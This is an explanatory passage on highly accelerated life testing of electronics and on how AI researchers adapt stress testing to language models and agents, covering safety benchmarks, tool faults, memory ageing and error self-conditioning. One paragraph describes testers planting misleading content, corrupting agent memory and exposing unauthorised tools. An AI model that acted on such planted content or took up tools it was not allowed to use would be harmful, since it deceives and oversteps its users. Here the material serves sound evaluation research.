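In the third stage, the engineers switch quickly between hot and cold to strain the joints between different materials. In its *Explanation of the Stress Tests*, CALCE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, advises setting the extremes within 5 to 10 degrees of the operating limits. For the controller, that could mean going from −20 °C to 80 °C and back. The engineering website Electronics360 gives 60 degrees a minute as an example rate, at which each change takes less than two minutes.

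In the fourth stage, a table shakes the product randomly in all directions, and the engineers increase the vibration in steps, up to perhaps 50 GRMS (a kind of average acceleration, in multiples of gravity). Hobbs prefers tables driven by repeated impacts because their strongest jolts are about ten times the average, versus about three times on a conventional table.

Finally, the engineers combine vibration with rapid temperature changes. CALCE describes this as the most severe condition, meant to catch defects that the earlier stages missed. DES leaves the search for the temperatures that destroy the product until the end. The engineers have only four prototypes, so losing one early would leave fewer for the remaining tests.

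### Finding the cause and changing the design

After each failure, the engineers look for the root cause. Suppose vibration snaps one of the controller's metal leads. Under a microscope, the engineers see that the lead broke at a nick, which they trace to a badly shaped tool in the factory. They replace the tool, build new units and repeat the conditions that broke the first lead, to check that the fix worked. Hobbs also wants them to record the problem so that the next design team does not repeat it. He complains that many companies only break products and repair the broken ones, which costs nearly as much as the full process and gains them little.

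The engineers first have to notice the failure, which can be difficult. A cracked solder joint may still conduct when its two faces touch. In one experiment Hobbs describes, a functional test at room temperature would have missed the intermittent faults in all 13 samples, because each fault appeared only under a particular combination of stresses, and the combination was different for every sample.

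A temporary repair is often enough to continue the test. If the controller's display is the first part to fail in the heat, the engineers can shield it and keep raising the temperature to find the next weakness. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that most products are very robust apart from a few components or design details. The engineers try to make those few as strong as the rest. According to Electronic Design's *Test-In Quality With HALT*, the process may be complete when a small increase in stress causes many failures at once. Going further might then require a major redesign or much more expensive components.

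The retest matters because a correction can cause new failures. Hobbs recalls a product whose engineers followed MIL-HDBK-217, the military handbook with the temperature factor, and added cooling fans. The fans collected lint and began to vibrate, which caused more failures. The engineers responded by adding more fans. Hobbs solved the problem by going back to one fan and having someone clean it occasionally.

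### Searching without a known mechanism

Engineers do not use HALT results to estimate lifetimes in normal use, so they can start without knowing the failure mechanism. Hobbs, in *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS*, advises engineers who do not know what they are looking for to apply the whole range of stresses and see what fails.

This works partly because flaws concentrate stress. For metal fatigue, Hobbs uses the approximation

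D = n × S^b

where D is the damage, n is the number of stress cycles, S is the mechanical stress, and b is between 8 and 12 for most materials. If a gap in a solder joint doubles the stress around it, and b is 10, damage builds up 2^10 times as fast there, or about 1,000 times. The flawed joint can therefore break after the sound joints have used up only 0.1% of their lives. The engineers do not need to know where the flaw is or what caused it.

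Testers don't need to apply the same kind of stress that would break the part in service. A lead that would snap after years of daily heating and cooling may snap within minutes on a shaking table, which can bend it thousands of times a second. Hobbs calls this the crossover effect in Electronic Design's *Reflections on HALT and HASS* (2005).

But a test that lasts only days can miss slow failure mechanisms. The National Research Council notes that humidity takes a long time to affect reliability, so engineers usually run HALT with only temperature and vibration. A few days of such testing might not have revealed the corrosion that moisture caused in Peck's chips, or the oil sludge that may have caused GE's compressor failures.

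### Why the results give no lifetime

Fatigue damage rises steeply with stress, which makes HALT fast but also makes its results hard to convert to time in service. Suppose engineers shake a product at three times its normal stress, with the same number of cycles per hour as in service. If b is 8, one hour of testing does as much damage as 6,561 hours of service, or nine months. If b is 12, it does as much as 61 years of service.

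Even with the right exponent, engineers could not calculate a lifetime from this test, because it mixes stresses. By the time a lead snaps at 30 GRMS, the prototype has been through cold steps, hot steps, rapid temperature changes and gentler vibration, and any of them may have weakened it. If temperature changes would have broken the same lead in service, the engineers have no ratio of test stress to normal stress to put into a formula, and would need to know how many minutes of vibration do as much damage as one cold night.

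The shaking table's setting also doesn't reliably indicate the stress inside the product. Hobbs warns in his Electronic Design article that a higher setting can reduce that stress, because the table may then vibrate less at a part's resonant frequency.

Engineers also change the design during the test. If the four prototypes reveal three weaknesses and the engineers fix each one before they continue, the three failures come from three different designs, none of which customers will buy. Escobar and Meeker therefore consider it difficult, or at least "very risky", to use HALT results to predict what will happen in normal use. In 2013 Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos listed attempts to predict life from HALT among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. The National Research Council does not count HALT as a form of accelerated life testing at all.

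HALT can make a product far more reliable, but the test results do not show how reliable it has become. Hobbs describes an electromechanical product in which several HALT programmes found 340 design and process problems. The manufacturer fixed them all before production, and the first production units had a mean time between failures of 55 years, although the product wore out after five. At that failure rate, about 9% of units would fail in the five years before wear-out. The 55-year figure describes the production units, not the prototypes broken in testing, and does not predict when the product wears out.

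### Which failures to fix

After a failure, engineers have to judge whether it could happen in service. Suppose a plastic clip in the controller melts at 120 °C. It will not melt at 50 °C, however long it is in service, so the engineers can ignore the failure. If a lead snaps under heavy vibration, the failure could matter even for a controller that will sit on an office shelf. The lead also bends slightly every time the controller warms up and cools down, and that damage accumulates, so the lead might break after several years. Engineers can start HALT without knowing the failure mechanism, but they have to understand how each part failed to tell these cases apart and decide what to change.

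Escobar and Meeker recommend this kind of assessment for every failure. They cite a case from Nelson's *Accelerated Testing* (1990) in which it evidently went wrong, a costly effort to remove a failure mode that high stress had caused and that would never have occurred in actual use. The National Research Council seems to regard such failures as typical of HALT, which it describes as inducing failures that are unlikely under normal operating conditions.

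Hobbs takes almost the opposite view. He writes that nearly everything engineers find in HALT eventually shows up in service, and that large margins lead directly to high reliability. He calls it a "major mistake" to leave a weakness alone because the stress that revealed it exceeded the normal level or never occurs in service. He thinks engineers should look at the failure mode and its mechanism, and ignore the type and level of stress.

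Hobbs's best evidence comes from a product whose designers refused to believe the HALT results. HALT on four units had taken a few weeks. The designers corrected nothing and ran 12 units around the clock under normal conditions for 16 weeks, about 32,000 hours in all. HALT had already found 97% of the problems that appeared, missing only one, which suggests that there were about 33. Hobbs blames the miss on a technician who had regreased a screw every evening during HALT without telling him.

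In another case, Hobbs tested three pieces of aircraft equipment that had failed many times in service. The manufacturer had spent years trying to reproduce the failures. HALT reproduced all three in three hours, two at temperatures slightly beyond the specification and one at four times the specified vibration, so an engineer who dismissed every failure outside the specification would have dismissed them all.

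These cases are good evidence that HALT finds failures that matter, but weaker evidence that most of the failures it finds matter, because Hobbs does not report how many of the problems HALT found in the four units never appeared in the 16-week test. He also ran companies that sold HALT training and equipment, and he says most of the leading users keep their results private, so outsiders can't check how typical his examples are. HALT does sometimes produce irrelevant failures, as in Nelson's case, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

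Most HALT programmes cannot answer that question either, because fixing a weakness removes the evidence. If a redesigned lead never breaks in service, nobody can tell whether the old one would have broken in its third year or not at all. The 16-week test was informative only because the designers refused to change the product.

The two sides are closer in practice than their general statements suggest. Hobbs was replying to an article that described HALT as extreme over-design that would eventually ruin a company. He agreed that endless improvement would do that, and said that some stress levels, such as temperatures above the melting point of solder, produce irrelevant failures. He would make a permanent correction only if it improved reliability in service at a reasonable cost, or saved money on stress screening, a production check in which the manufacturer briefly stresses finished units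 to expose faulty ones.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody is sure whether a weakness would cause failures in the field. Hobbs prefers to fix it, because analysis can cost more than the correction and still be wrong. He reports that a missed opportunity to fix a weakness typically cost Hewlett-Packard $10 million in field failures in the 1990s. A $100,000 correction is then worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above 1%. But if the correction adds $3 to the cost of each of two million units, the chance would have to be above 60%. Hobbs's rule therefore makes sense for inexpensive corrections, such as a different screw or a better-shaped tool, but the mechanism is worth studying carefully before switching to an expensive component.

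### When nothing fails

Some engineers treat survival in an extreme test as proof of reliability. In *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Thomas describes reliability claims based on testing very few units, often made before regular production, at a single very high stress. He points out that these claims assume a known relationship between stress level and the probability of failure.

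Suppose four prototypes survive a short test at 110 °C, and the hottest temperature in service is 70 °C. The result shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 53% of units would fail the test at 110 °C. To set a lower limit for 70 °C, the engineers have to assume how much units differ in the temperature they can withstand. If those temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, at most about 1 unit in 24,000 would fail at 70 °C. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the limit is 1 in 37. The test provides no information about which standard deviation is right. Both figures ignore ageing and assume that the prototypes are as strong as the units customers will buy. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that carefully made prototypes are often stronger than mass-produced units.

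A test may also produce no failures because the stress never reached the product, in which case the result is little evidence of the product's strength. Hobbs has seen mountings that absorbed the vibration, and protective circuits that drained away a raised voltage before it reached the parts under test.

| | HALT | Quantitative accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses and remove them | Estimate life under use conditions |
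| Stress levels | Raised in steps until something fails, often with several stresses at once | Planned levels above normal, low enough to avoid new mechanisms |
| Knowledge needed beforehand | How to apply the stresses and detect a failure | The failure mechanism, and a theory or long experience that links its speed to the stress |
| Knowledge needed after a failure | The root cause, and whether it could occur in service | Whether the expected mechanism caused it |
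| Output | Failure modes, operating and destruct limits, and an improved design | A distribution of lifetimes under use conditions |
| What engineers can conclude if nothing fails | These units withstood these stresses for the length of the test, provided that the stresses reached them and the monitoring worked | The failure rate in service is probably below a certain limit, provided that the acceleration factor is right |

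## Language-model tests modelled on accelerated testing

Researchers who test AI systems have borrowed from both HALT and quantitative accelerated testing, and they often call either kind of test "stress" or "accelerated" testing. The kind of test they built determines what they can predict about normal use from its results.

### Three ways to accelerate an AI test

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue for applying accelerated testing to AI systems. They suggest running the system more often (use-rate acceleration), giving it difficult inputs (input-data acceleration), or presenting situations that the training data never covered (environment acceleration). For example, a tester could drive an autonomous car 200 miles a day instead of 20, or show a facial recognition system identical twins. They doubt that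 testers can speed up ageing, because software usually does not age, and they note that temperature and voltage are of no use as stresses on an algorithm.

Raising the use rate of a language model helps less than it seems to. If a small company's chatbot answers 1,000 requests a day, a tester who sends 100,000 a day covers 100 days of use in one. The weights stay the same between requests, so this conversion is probably more reliable than it was for the washing-machine bearing. But the tester still pays for every request. And a popular model that already answers millions of requests a day leaves little room to raise the rate, as with the satellite component that runs around the clock.

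Difficult inputs can save requests, because the tester spends them where failures are likely. Hong and colleagues describe the failure rate of an AI system with a sum:

failure rate = λ₁ × p₁ + λ₂ × p₂ + …

Each λ is the rate at which one type of troublesome event, such as a noisy image, occurs, and each p is the probability that the system fails when that event occurs. The formula suggests an acceleration factor, though the paper doesn't derive one. If a test makes the first type of event 1,000 times as common and leaves p₁ unchanged, the factor for failures caused by that type of event is 1,000.

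Suppose that one in 10,000 attempts to open a face-operated lock comes from the owner's twin, and that the lock opens for 30% of twins. Testing only twins gives an acceleration factor of 10,000, so in normal use the lock should wrongly open for a twin in 3 of every 100,000 attempts. If glare also makes it open for a stranger once in 100,000 attempts, the true rate is 4 in 100,000, but testing only twins would not detect the difference. The calculation also requires knowing how often twins try the lock in normal use, which the test can't measure.

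Hong and colleagues call modelling the acceleration factor the "key step" in predicting reliability under normal use, but leave it to future work. They cite an experiment that compared simulated tests of autonomous cars with tests on a track. Of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the scenarios that were safe in simulation were also safe there. Testers could use figures like these to correct a simulated failure rate, although results on a test track may still differ from those on public roads.

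*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, which Hong co-wrote, extends the same three types of acceleration to agents. Testers can plant misleading content where an agent will read it, corrupt its memory, put unauthorised tools within its reach, or make its tools crash, omit data or return wrong values. The review gives no acceleration factor for any of these. It describes them as ways to see how performance degrades and to check that people can detect and contain failures before similar conditions arise in service. This is much closer to HALT than to predicting a lifetime. The review also warns that, without field records, mechanisms found in simulated tasks cannot yet support estimates of failure rates.

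The review's laboratory example has the same limit. Experimenters attacked an image classifier with altered pictures at several noise levels and recorded its errors as they retrained it. The resulting curve showed how accuracy fell and recovered, but not how often the classifier would fail on ordinary pictures.

### Repeating the same prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies accelerated testing directly to language models. The tester sends the same prompt many times and measures the share of outputs that fail. The main stress is the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the most probable token.

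Broadwater calls the method accelerated because it gathers evidence of failures faster than an ordinary benchmark, which tries each prompt only one to three times, and "not because it assumes temporal wear-out". The method treats each output as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, p, so a service that handles Q requests should expect Q × p failures. In terms of lifetime distributions, this is a constant failure rate. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation, since outputs from the same servers may fail together, which would make the estimates less certain than they look.

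A calibration run used one small open model, Google's Gemma 3N E4B. Its failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0, so the acceleration factor over the whole range is only 1.4. If a fault appeared once in 100,000 outputs at temperature 0 and its rate rose by the same factor, a tester at temperature 1.0 would need about 72,000 outputs to see it once.

It is also doubtful that the higher temperatures are a stress. In the main comparison, Broadwater went no higher than 0.8, to stay close to common settings in deployed products. If a product runs at 0.8, a test at 0.8 matches its use conditions, and temperature 0 is the artificial setting. The tester can then measure the failure rate at the customer's setting directly, without extrapolating.

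The main comparison covered four models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model. Broadwater took about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies. Each model received every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the outputs, and anything other than a safe and coherent answer counted as a failure.

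Repeated sampling is good at finding prompts that fail only some of the time. If a prompt draws a harmful answer on 5% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one is 14% in three attempts and 99% in 100. In Broadwater's results, all four models had fewer failure-free prompts under repeated sampling than under three attempts.

However, repetition should not change the average failure rate, because three attempts per prompt are as likely to overstate it as to understate it. Broadwater reports that Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal safety scores after three attempts, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, but failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time over 100 attempts. Under the same published scoring rules, the 100 attempts would give scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. These are too far below the three-attempt scores to be explained by chance, and the prompts and temperature were the same, so the two evaluations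 probably differed in something besides the number of attempts.

### When the stress lowers the failure rate

When the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma barely changed, while the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%. A stress used to accelerate a test should increase failures. The types of failure may explain why this one reduced them in GPT-OSS.

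| Output at temperature 0 | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No clear refusal of a harmful request | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish. If its failures totalled only 3% of outputs at temperature 0.8, the share of outputs that were gibberish must have at least halved, perhaps because some randomness stops the model from repeating itself. Broadwater breaks down the failures only for temperature 0, so it is unknown how the rate of other failures (harmful answers and missing refusals) changed. They made up 1.7% of outputs at temperature 0, and at 0.8 they could have disappeared or risen to as much as 3%. In the worst case, they would have nearly doubled while total failures fell by more than half.

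This is an inference from the totals, but it shows why a single factor for all "failures" would be misleading. Heat slows the hot-electron damage that Pecht describes, and here, as there, testers would have to sort the failures by type at every temperature before calculating any factor.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater's shorter paper on the same method, reports that the proportions of the different failures changed with temperature in the calibration run, but it gives no figures. It also describes failures as rising with temperature in the four-model comparison, which conflicts with the longer paper. The longer paper is more reliable on this point because it plots each model's failure rate with equal numbers of outputs at each temperature.

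The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful outputs count, Gemma fails 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS. Adding missing refusals raises the ratio to 11, and adding gibberish lowers it to 2.5. Under the judge's instructions, even a harmless academic answer to a harmful request counted as a failure unless it included an explicit refusal.

The choice of prompts had a much larger effect than temperature. At temperature 0, Gemma failed on 5.5% of attempts with the calibration prompts and 19.5% with the comparison prompts, a ratio of 3.5. Broadwater converts the second figure into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests, and cautions that such estimates hold only for the conditions tested. That figure would apply to a service whose users sent only these 90 prompts, in equal numbers. If one request in 1,000 resembled them and the rest were harmless, the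 model would produce about 20 failures per 100,000 requests.

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing is closer in purpose to life prediction than to HALT, because it estimates how often failures occur and nobody changes the model between rounds. But it has no acceleration factor for converting the failure rate in the test to the rate in normal use. Nearly all of its power comes from repetition, much like testing more chips at room temperature.

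### Reworded requests and failing tools

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents that book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and process shopping orders. A program checked the outcome of each of the 20 tasks, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation on the right flight. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion also reviews its own failures.

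Gupta raised two stresses in steps. The first was the wording of the request. At the lighter level, the benchmark replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the conditions. At the heavier level, it also paraphrased the request and added irrelevant details and corrections. The second was tool faults, such as timeouts, rate-limit errors, incomplete data and changed data formats, which affected roughly 15–20% of tool calls.

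Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the heavier level of rewording. Each level had 160 runs, so failures rose from 5 to 19. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gupta reports 84.0% for Gemini with reworded requests and tool faults together. The effect of the faults is hard to separate because Gupta describes the 96.9% as a result without faults, but it corresponds to a whole number of runs only if the runs with faults are included.

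Another 320 runs tested the faults by type, with 80 runs for each. Timeouts led to one failed run, incomplete data to two, a mixture of faults to three, and limits on the number of requests to five. Gupta concludes that request limits do the most harm, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, agents that hit a limit tended to abandon the task instead of trying again, which seems worth fixing.

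The rewording is another stress that may be no harsher than normal use. Customers do paraphrase, add irrelevant details and change their minds, so the neatly worded baseline could be the less realistic condition. The tool faults are harsher than normal use, since few companies would keep a tool that failed on one call in six. A tester would therefore need to convert the result to a lower fault rate.

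That conversion depends on how the agent responds to a fault. Suppose 17.5% of tool calls fail in the test and 0.1% fail in service. For an agent that gives up after one failed call, the acceleration factor is 175. An agent that retries once gives up only when both calls fail, which happens about 3% of the time in the test and one time in a million in service, so its factor is about 30,600. This assumes that the two faults are unrelated. During a real outage, the second call would probably fail as well, and the factor would be far smaller. In Gupta's test, the ReAct agents recovered from 81% of the faults they met and the Reflexion agents from 67%, so the agents responded to faults in a mixture of ways.

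Gupta's rule for normal use is to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. No production data support this rule, and the benchmark's results could support very different predictions depending on how they are applied. Success fell from 96.9% to 84.0%, a ratio of 0.87, and multiplying 90% by that ratio would give 78%. But the failure rate rose about fivefold, from 3.1% to 16.0%, and applying that increase to a 10% failure rate would leave 49% success.

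ReliabilityBench is more convincing as a search for weaknesses. Like HALT, it raises the stress in steps and combines stresses. Gupta defines a critical threshold, the point at which success drops below an acceptable level, which corresponds to an operating limit in HALT. However, the experiment stopped before the heaviest planned level of rewording, and Gupta did not repair and retest the agents.

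### Searching for weaknesses and separating mechanisms

*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that is even closer to HALT. A program edits prompts over several rounds to make a model's unsupported claims more severe, and the later rounds produced more than half of the average increase. When the researchers gave the edited prompts to other models, the overall severity was similar, but different prompts caused the failures. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each model.

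The researchers describe these prompts as adversarial stress tests, not as a sample of what users ask, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often a model would fail in normal use. They also warn that editing a prompt can change the original task. A model might then fail at a question that no user would ask, much as the plastic clip in the HALT example melted at a temperature it would never reach in use. Someone has to read the failures to decide which ones matter.

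Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, started with the mechanisms instead. They trace an agent's ageing to changes in its memory. Details disappear when the agent condenses old conversations. Similar entries make the right one harder to retrieve, outdated facts stay in use, and routine maintenance, such as replacing the model that manages the memory, can erase what the agent knew.

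The researchers tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions and measured each failure mechanism separately. With GPT-4o mini, a system that stored the whole history and searched it lost no facts, but gave outdated answers for 57% of the facts that had changed. A system that kept rewriting its memory within a word limit gave outdated answers for only 19%, but had lost 88% of the facts it was tested on. An overall accuracy score would have combined these two failures.

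Zhu and colleagues also examine a failed agent much as an engineer takes apart a broken product. They repeat the question, first with a perfect search of the agent's memory and then with the original evidence placed directly in its context. If the agent succeeds only in the second case, the memory never stored the fact in a usable form. If it still fails, the problem is in how the model uses the evidence.

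Of these tests, this one comes closest to meeting the first requirement for life prediction, a known mechanism, but it provides no factor for converting simulated sessions into months of real use. The number of sessions would not be enough for that conversion, because the researchers also chose how often facts changed and how many similar entries competed with each one. In longer runs of 200 sessions, they found that the searching system's accuracy fell once a fact had more versions than the number of entries a search returned. If a search returns ten entries, a test with 20 versions of each fact could produce many failures that a user whose facts change three times would never see.

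## Whether stress speeds up the same failure in a language model

Zhu and colleagues traced their agents' ageing to stored memory, and there are few other possible causes when the weights are fixed. Answering a request doesn't change them, so the same context gives the same probabilities on the first request and the ten-millionth.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran identical 400-step tasks several times on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the sampling temperature at 0. When Serval reloaded the model before each run, every repeat of a task produced the same number of errors, over a total of 6,000 steps. Without reloading between runs, the repeats differed by at most one error in 4,800 steps. There were too few repeats to detect slow wear, but nothing in the model would cause it. A developer may replace the weights, but that creates a new product and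 does not count as wear.

Anything that builds up during a long run must therefore be in the context, in a stored memory or in the surroundings, such as the files and databases an agent works on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists typical places, including intermediate tables, stored descriptions of a database, unfinished code edits and guesses the agent recorded earlier. If an agent forgets to exclude refunded orders when it builds a sales table, every report based on that table will overstate sales. The reports will be consistent with one another, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

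Failures of this kind are common in recent models. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to errors specific to long tasks. The most common of these errors were wrong intermediate results that spread to later turns.

### What a usable account would contain

To calculate an acceleration factor, testers need a cause, a quantity they can raise, and a law that links the quantity to the failure rate. In Peck's work on corroding chips, the cause was moisture, the quantity was relative humidity, and the law was a power law with an exponent of −2.66. Language models fail more often on longer tasks, but many things increase with the number of steps, so this observation alone doesn't identify the cause.

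Serval's experiment shows the difficulty. The model received 400 records one at a time and answered each with a running count, the record's code and the sum of two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Over 20 runs, the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% per step after it. On a graph of failure rate against age, this rise would look like wear-out.

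But the model did not get worse at catching duplicates 5 or 40 records apart. It missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The rise in errors came partly from duplicates 150 or 300 records apart, which can occur only later in a run, and partly from false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. It raised one false alarm among 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 among 3,740 in the second.

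Distance is not a simple stress either, since the model missed 20 of 80 duplicates at a distance of 150 but only 8 of 80 at 300. Lengthening the task simultaneously raises the distance, the context length and the number of codes to remember, and Serval's design cannot separate their effects. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform for a user whose tasks are just as long but contain few codes.

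### Errors that make further errors more likely

A better candidate mechanism is that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

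All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, had made at least one error in more than half its runs within 15 turns. If accuracy were a constant p per turn, a share p^t of runs would be free of errors after t turns, which corresponds to a lifetime distribution with a shape parameter of 1. The turn at which half the runs have failed would then be

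H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

That gives 69 turns for an accuracy of 99%, and 15 turns for 95.5%. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so the risk of a first error probably rose too, as it does in a product that wears out.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, in its usual format and with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error did not automatically lower the later score. For example, if a planted total was 40 when it should have been 50, and the next number was 7, 47 counted as correct.

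Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone did some harm. Planting more errors in the history lowered it further. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and those with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too.

With the Qwen3 models' thinking mode on, in which a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, or because training rewarded correct results instead of the most likely continuation of a text. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

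Deleting old turns from the context also helped, as expected if errors in those turns were the cause. Deletion suits this task because the model needs only the latest total. *LEAD* (2026) finds that splitting a task into isolated steps contributes more to reliable long runs than shortening the context does.

By planting errors in the history, researchers can give the same model different pasts and compare the results, an advantage that engineers testing bearings do not have. In ordinary runs, a model that made many early errors may have had a harder list of numbers, so a link between early and late errors would be weak evidence that the early errors caused the later ones. Planting errors also saves time, because researchers can test turn 100 without generating the first 99. However, a history written by a researcher may not have the same effect as one the model produced itself.

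### Planted errors and natural ones

Serval planted a different error by adding 10 to the running count in the model's latest answer at about step 100 of each of 20 runs. In all 20, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. In arms of the experiment without such interference, the model had counted perfectly for 8,000 steps.

Every later count was wrong for a user who wanted the true count, but would have been correct under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, because the model added one to the previous number each time. Errors can therefore spread in at least two ways. In Serval's runs, a single wrong value persisted, so the user's loss depends mostly on when the first error occurs. In the running-total task, the model became more likely to make new errors, so the number of earlier errors matters too. A test that plants one type of error could predict the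 other poorly.

The evidence from practical tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three sets of agent tasks, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimated that roughly 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA, which tests general assistants, compared with 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it never understood the task, in which case the first mistake did not cause the second. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging single steps on these tasks is subjective, and cite this as a reason for using an artificial task.

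It also matters whether anything alerts the agent to its error. Small models often make errors without a tester planting them. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made at least one explicit error in 79% of its runs on one set of agent tasks and 96% on another, and it had limited ability to recover. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most of the tested systems eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled to keep track of details without an error message to prompt them. A tester who plants errors that trigger a message may therefore find an agent robust, even though a wrong figure that triggers no message would mislead it for the rest of the run.

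The resemblance between planted and natural errors may also change as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are particularly bad at correcting. If that is right, a planted arithmetic slip resembles a weak model's typical error more than a strong model's. A mistaken idea of what the customer wants would match a strong model's errors better, but would be much harder to plant at a chosen rate.

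### Whether a rate law holds

Even if planted errors were perfect copies of natural ones, testers would need a formula for their effect. Sinha and colleagues show that accuracy falls as the share of errors rises, but they do not offer such a formula. A very simple one would be

e = e₀ + a × x

Here e is the error rate on the next turn, x is the share of earlier turns with errors, e₀ is the error rate after a perfect history, and a is the strength of the effect. If e₀ is 1% and a is 0.5, a history in which half the answers are wrong raises the next error rate to 26%, which a tester could detect with 100 samples. In normal use, x and the error rate would both be about 2%. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from 1% would take about 2,300 samples for each type of history, so testers have a good reason to plant more errors than would occur naturally.

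The result is sensitive to a, because each error raises the chance of the next. The table gives the average error rates from the formula when e₀ is 1% and the model starts with an empty history.

| Strength of the effect, a | Error rate at turn 100 | Error rate at turn 10,000 | Eventual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 6.6% | 10% |

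At turn 100, the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is about one error in a hundred turns, but eventually it doubles the error rate. Both estimates assume that the straight line holds down to the low shares of errors in normal use. If only runs of mistakes affected models, and occasional ones didn't, a value of a measured with half the history wrong would exaggerate the effect. But testers can plant as few errors as they like, so with enough samples they could check the formula near normal conditions, which engineers testing with an oven can rarely do.

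A formula for one model would probably not apply to another. For the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, *a* would be close to zero. Sinha and colleagues declined to derive a law even for how a model's size affects the length of task it can complete, because they could test at most four sizes from one family.

In Serval's tests of four sizes of Qwen3, larger models were not consistently more reliable. After step 173, the 8-billion-weight model made its first duplicate-recognition error at 28 times the rate of the 32-billion-weight model. But the running count went wrong in 14 of 20 runs with the smallest model, in none with the two middle-sized models, and in 2 of 20 with the largest.

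The largest model's runs also tended towards extremes. Five of its 20 runs failed in some way within 25 steps and six ran all 400 steps without failing, whereas only two of the 8-billion-weight model's 20 runs did either. If this pattern is real, the two models' distributions of lifetimes differ in shape as well as scale, and no single factor could convert one into the other. Serval treats the pattern cautiously because it was statistically significant only under the less strict of two corrections for multiple comparisons.

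Adding material to the context can cause a failure of its own. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the running count went wrong in all 20 runs. A shorter block listing the codes seen so far did the same, but sooner, at a median of step 18 instead of step 114. The amount of added text therefore does not determine the damage. The same list did, however, reduce duplicate-recognition errors to about a quarter.

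A test that pads a context to imitate a long task might measure a failure caused by the padding itself. Whether that failure matters depends on the product. Many agents have a memory system that inserts text before each message, so for them the padding might be realistic.

### Looking inside the model

Serval also tested a repair. With the irrelevant text still in place, a line stating the correct count before each record prevented every counting error, while neutral text of the same length did not. This shows that the model could use the right number when it had one, but it does not identify the process that went wrong. The model may treat its previous answer as authoritative, apply a rule of adding one, or continue a visible pattern, and its outputs would look the same in each case.

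An engineer would cut open the failed part. The nearest equivalent for a language model is interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a model while it runs. Researchers can record these numbers, called activations, for many prompts of two types, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, for classifying a prompt as one type or the other from its activations. The probe gives a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can add or subtract that direction as the model runs, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes.

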